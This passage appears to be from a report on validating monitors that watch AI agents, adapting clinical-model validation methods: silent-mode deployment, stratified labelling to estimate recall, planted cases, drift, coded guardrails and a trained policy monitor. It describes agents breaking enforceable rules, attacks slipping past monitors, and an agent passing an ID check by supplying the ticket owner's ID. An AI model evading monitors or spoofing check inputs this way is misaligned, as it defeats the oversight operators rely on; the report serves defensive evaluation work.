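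The monitor then runs in what hospitals call silent mode, where it scores live sessions but nobody acts on the scores. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) suggest in *All models are local* that hospitals do this after a test on historical data, or instead of one if they have no such data. Existing safeguards, such as a person who approves payments, should stay in place because a silent monitor doesn't block anything. Silent mode also reveals whether a monitor produces too many alerts to handle before they disrupt anyone's work. Two general-purpose models that Liu and colleagues ran without further training flagged 42% and 50% of traces, when only 14.8% were labelled anomalous.

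Logging an agent's calls without influencing the agent can take extra steps. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, counted rule violations by having their checks record bad calls instead of rejecting them. Some checks needed a field that the original tool lacked, such as the ID of the user cancelling a ticket, and adding it could have changed the agent's behaviour. So they paused the agent, had it redo the call with the extra field, recorded the result, and resumed the session from the original call.

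Next, the company divides the logged sessions into groups, for example by score, and samples randomly from each group at a known rate. The sample must include unflagged sessions, or verification bias will make recall look far too high.

Reviewers should label the sample without knowing the monitor's verdict, since they might look harder for faults in a session they know was flagged. In the study by Liu and colleagues, two people labelled traces without seeing the existing labels or each other's. They agreed on whether a trace was anomalous in 278 of the 300 cases (a kappa of 0.62). In a separate set of 140 traces, chosen to contain more anomalies, human labellers agreed on only 118. Reviewers who agree on most ordinary traffic can therefore still disagree often about the cases that determine recall.

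To estimate recall and the false-positive rate, the company weights the reviewed sessions so that they represent their whole group, as in the Begg and Greenes correction. If reviewers read n of the N sessions in a group, each reviewed session counts as N/n sessions.

The company can then choose a threshold on one part of the labelled sessions and measure the error rates on the rest. Using the same sessions for both makes the monitor look better than it is. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own study, where they also used the test data for their detector's main result to choose the training schedule and model version. If a new threshold isn't enough, the company can try the larger updates described earlier, from shifting the intercept to a full refit, but these need more labels.

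### How many sessions to label

For a monitor, the medical rule of thumb mentioned earlier means finding at least 100 to 200 harmful sessions. The table shows what this requires if the company labels a simple random sample, and how precisely it could then measure a recall of 80%. We calculated the intervals ourselves.

| Harmful sessions in the sample | 95% interval for recall | Sessions to label at 2% prevalence | Sessions to label at 0.1% prevalence |
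|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58%–92% | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 71%–87% | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 200 | 74%–85% | 10,000 | 200,000 |

At ten minutes per session, 100,000 sessions would keep one reviewer busy for about ten years.

Stratified sampling, in which reviewers read a larger share of some groups of sessions than of others, can cut this work. Suppose the monitor flagged 1,000 of a company's 100,000 sessions. Reviewers read all 1,000, one in six of the unflagged sessions with higher scores, and one in sixty of the rest.

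| Group | Sessions | Reviewed | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 70 | 70 |
| Unflagged, higher scores | 9,000 | 1,500 | 4 | 24 |
| Unflagged, lowest scores | 90,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewers read 4,000 sessions instead of 100,000 and get a precision of 7%, a false-positive rate of 0.9%, and an estimated recall of 74% (70 out of 94).

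The first two figures are fairly reliable, but the recall isn't. When none of n randomly chosen sessions is harmful, the true share could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.2%, or 180 of the 90,000 lowest-scoring sessions, which would put recall at 26%. If the reviewers had found one harmful session in that group, it would have counted as 60, and the estimated recall would have dropped from 74% to 45%. To rule out more than about 10 misses in the group, they would have to read 27,000 of its sessions and find no harmful ones.

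Excluding sessions where harm is impossible can reduce the number that reviewers must read. Suppose the company is looking for unauthorised payments, deletions and messages, and 80,000 of the lowest-scoring sessions used only tools that read files, so they need no review. If the reviewers then read 1,500 of the remaining 10,000 and find nothing, the upper limit on misses falls to 20 and recall is at least about 61%, ignoring sampling error in the middle group. This depends on the list of read-only tools being correct.

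### What planted cases can and can't show

A company can also stage harmful sessions, for example by putting a false account number in a test invoice. With 200 staged sessions, it can estimate recall with the same statistical precision as with 200,000 random sessions at 0.1% prevalence. It can run them in a copy of its own systems, so the tools, log format and permissions match those in real use. To measure how well the monitor detects successful attacks, the company should count only the sessions where the agent took the harmful step.

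The resulting recall applies only to the kinds of harm someone thought to plant. If staff write all 200 cases from a few templates, the effective sample size may be closer to the number of templates. Planted cases may also be easier to catch than real ones. Claude Code's classifier missed 11% of planted commands and 17% of real cases, but there were too few real cases to establish a difference.

Planted cases can't show how common violations are in everyday use, so they can't give the monitor's precision there. Hong and colleagues found that an agent running on GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 23% of ordinary medical-record tasks and in 62% of tasks written to provoke violations. The 62% figure depends on how the researchers wrote the tasks, so it doesn't show how often a hospital's staff would see a violation.

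A practical approach is to estimate the false-positive rate from random sessions, test the monitor on planted cases of known kinds of harm, and keep reviewing a small sample of unflagged sessions for other kinds.

### When a checked monitor becomes outdated

A clinical model can pass a local validation and become inaccurate later. Davis, Lasko and colleagues used patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 to build several kinds of model for predicting acute kidney injury, then tested them on admissions up to 2012 (*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, 2017). The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model's risk predictions became increasingly too high. Over the same period, the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. An average predicted risk that stayed at 7.7% would have been about a quarter too high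 by the end.

EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model described earlier, drifted further. Its ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.73 to 0.37 in ten years, again without a systematic decline in how well it ranked patients by risk.

*Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, also found that calibration worsened before ranking did. It linked the decline more strongly to missing inputs, delayed data and changes in the available features than to changes in the patients. These are only associations, but they suggest some warning signs for monitors. A company can track the share of empty fields, unknown tool names and cut-off results every day without labelling any data.

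Some medical models are updated on a fixed schedule. QRISK, for example, is updated every year, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. Davis and colleagues advise against relying only on annual or twice-yearly updates, because performance can change quickly in between.

A yearly check would be far too infrequent for an agent whose model, tools and permissions change within weeks. Even collecting the data for one validation may take too long. A company with 1,000 sessions a week would need five weeks to collect 100 harmful sessions at 2% prevalence, and almost two years at 0.1%, by which time many of the sessions would come from outdated versions of the agent.

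Specific changes should therefore trigger a recheck.

| Change | Why it matters | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New model, prompt or settings for the monitor | Any score or verdict can change | Rerun the monitor on stored labelled sessions |
| New model for the agent | The agent may make different mistakes, more or less often | Label a new sample of flagged and unflagged sessions |
| New or renamed tool | The monitor may misread it, or never review its calls | Plant harmful calls and label some harmless ones |
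| Wider or narrower permissions | The same action may now have a different label | Revise the definition of harm and relabel affected sessions |
| New logging software | The monitor's inputs change | Convert stored sessions to the new format and compare scores |
| Sudden change in alerts or missing fields | The cause may be a fault, a new workload or an attack | Read a sample before moving the threshold |

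Testing on stored sessions can detect a change in the monitor but not in the agent, because the sessions record what the old agent did. A new agent model can greatly change how often anomalies occur, even when the work stays the same. Liu and colleagues ran six models on tasks from the same benchmark. In the test data, 8% of traces from GLM-4.5-Air had an anomaly label, compared with 20% from DeepSeek-R1. Switching from GLM-4.5-Air to DeepSeek-R1 could therefore more than double the prevalence of anomalies, which would change the monitor's precision.

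The monitor itself may still work well after the switch to a new model. When Liu and colleagues left all traces from one of the six models out of training, their detector's F1 on that model's traces was 0.77, compared with 0.79 when the training data included them. They held out only one model, and its tools and trace layout had already appeared in the training data, so a switch that also brings new tools would need a fuller check.

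### Should local checks replace external validation?

Youssef and colleagues propose that each hospital test a model before using it and repeatedly afterwards, rather than treat external validation as the main test. They make the case in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (*Nature Medicine*, 2023).

Their best argument is that many models depend on how a hospital works as well as on patients' bodies. They would question how a model that predicts readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how much patients, care and record-keeping differ. They also note that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, and that a model's usefulness depends on what local staff do with its output. The argument applies even more strongly to agent monitors, since almost everything a monitor reads,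 from tool names to permissions, is specific to the organisation.

Their main example is Epic's sepsis model. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.83 from three health systems, and later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64, though a stricter definition of sepsis may explain some of the gap. Epic then announced that it would tune the model to each hospital. But the example also supports external validation, which exposed the problem, including for hospitals that had never tested the model themselves.

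Van Calster and colleagues also want local validation and regular monitoring. They differ from Youssef and colleagues mainly in arguing that studies across many sites are still needed, because performance varies between places and a study at one site cannot measure that variation. *From bedside to bench* similarly calls external validation essential for any tool that people will use outside the setting where it was developed, partly because it tests whether the relationship between predictors and outcomes holds elsewhere.

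Some organizations may lack the money or expertise to test a monitor locally. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their records systems, according to ASTP/ONC, the federal health IT office. A University of Minnesota brief reports that 61% of hospitals had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, and that hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to do so. If local validation were the only safeguard, the hospitals least able to test a model would have the least protection. Small companies that buy a monitor are likely to be in the same position.

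*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* argues that the evidence a model needs depends on where it will be used. A hospital that builds a model for its own use can rely on local tests, including a silent period, but a model meant for other hospitals also needs testing across institutions.

Companies can measure a monitor's false-positive rate themselves, but to measure recall, most will probably need pooled results from many sites, supplemented by cases they plant themselves. Replacing external validation entirely with local testing would therefore remove much of the evidence about missed cases, which are harder to measure locally than false positives.

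### Rules written for one site's tools

A company can rely less on a monitor's ability to transfer by writing some of its rules as ordinary program code. Hong and colleagues call such checks symbolic guardrails. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the code checks that the ticket belongs to the user making the request. The check doesn't estimate anything, so it has no error rate to carry over from another site and only has to be correct for the site where it is used.

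In one study, code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 requirements in the policies for three agents: an airline assistant, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. All but five of the 93 needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool's arguments or asking the user to confirm. The other five required tracking the order of tool calls or the flow of information.

Without these checks, the agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task, even though the rules were in their prompts. With the checks, the figure was zero by design, because the code rejects every call it recognises as a violation and the test counted only those violations. The checks did not seem to make the agents less useful. The in-car assistant completed 72% of its tasks with them and 59% without. The airline assistant on GPT-5 completed 70% with them and 68%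 without, a difference of one task in 50. Hong and colleagues think the error messages help the agent find a permitted way to finish.

Code can't enforce the remaining quarter of the requirements. These concern the agent's tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and matters of judgement, such as whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. Some enforceable rules are also hard to write. The researchers left out ten medical rules because they lacked the expertise to specify details such as the right dosage units for each drug. A language model had written the medical policy, so the 74% may not hold for a hospital's own rules.

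Checkable rules suit agents with a narrow job. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 agent safety benchmarks and found only five that stated such rules for the agent as a whole, all for agents limited to one domain. Listing every forbidden action is much harder for a coding agent that can run any command.

A check also depends on the information it receives. In the airline example, the agent supplies the user ID that the code compares with the ticket. An agent could pass the check by supplying the ticket owner's ID, so a company should take the ID from the login instead. Rules can become outdated too. A limit attached to send_payment won't cover a second payment tool that the company adds later, so it is safer to put the limit in the payment system itself.

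### Monitors adapted to a written policy

A company can give a monitor its policy as text when the rules are hard to write as code. A better prompt can help a lot. When Liu and colleagues expanded the prompt to include their guide to the five kinds of anomaly, GPT-5.4's F1 on the 300 human-labelled traces rose from 0.29 to 0.56, and MiniMax-M3's rose from 0.30 to 0.70. Only 25 of those traces were anomalous, so the exact gains are uncertain.

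*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains a monitor on policy violations. In simulated workplaces with resettable databases, software fills in a rule template, such as "each transfer must not exceed $500", and a language model writes requests that would lead an agent to follow or break the rule. Another model, acting as the agent, proposes tool calls without having read the policy. The software runs the calls, and a language model labels them using the results. The monitor learns to judge each call from the information available before the call runs. Over ten rounds, the model writing the requests also learns from those that got past the monitor.

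The trained monitor, a version of Qwen3-14B, was tested on workplaces that were not in its training data. In the table, an attack counts as successful if at least one forbidden call runs. The last column is the share of harmless sessions with a refusal or a blocked call.

| Method | Successful attacks | Harmless sessions refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the agent's own prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
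| Qwen3-14B monitor before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B monitor after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as monitor, untrained | 10.5% | 5.2% |

These results are for workplace types that also appeared in training. On types absent from training, the trained monitor let through 7.9% of attacks and blocked 5.9% of harmless sessions.

Much of the gain from training resembles a change in the threshold for blocking. The monitor can block a call or ask for verification, and the table counts only blocks. If requests for verification also count as blocks, the untrained monitor lets through 3.2% of attacks and stops 14.6% of harmless sessions, while the trained one lets through 3.0% and stops 12.5%. Training still helps, but far less than in the table, and a company could get most of the reduction in attacks by treating the untrained monitor's requests for verification as blocks.

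The new workplaces also used the same ten families of rules and the same templates as the training data, so the test is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle new kinds of policy. Results from outside the simulation were less encouraging. On VIOLA, a collection of sessions in which several agents work together, training reduced the missed violations from 26 of 96 to 18, but the trained monitor wrongly blocked 12 of the 18 harmless sessions, compared with 11 before training. In a pilot with 180 cases from another simulator, training reduced the missed violations from 18 of 90 to 2, but the trained monitor wrongly blocked about 12 more of the 90 harmless cases than the untrained version did.

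Shang and colleagues did not compare their monitor with a complete set of coded rules. That comparison would matter because they kept only test cases that their own rule-checking program could judge. A company could enforce many of the program's rules in code, such as limits on amounts and dates, if it had the necessary information before the call.

A company could use the same method to generate training cases from its own tools and policies, which might avoid some of the losses on VIOLA and in the pilot. It would need a copy of its systems that it can reset after every call. Nobody has yet measured how well a monitor trained this way works on a company's real traffic.
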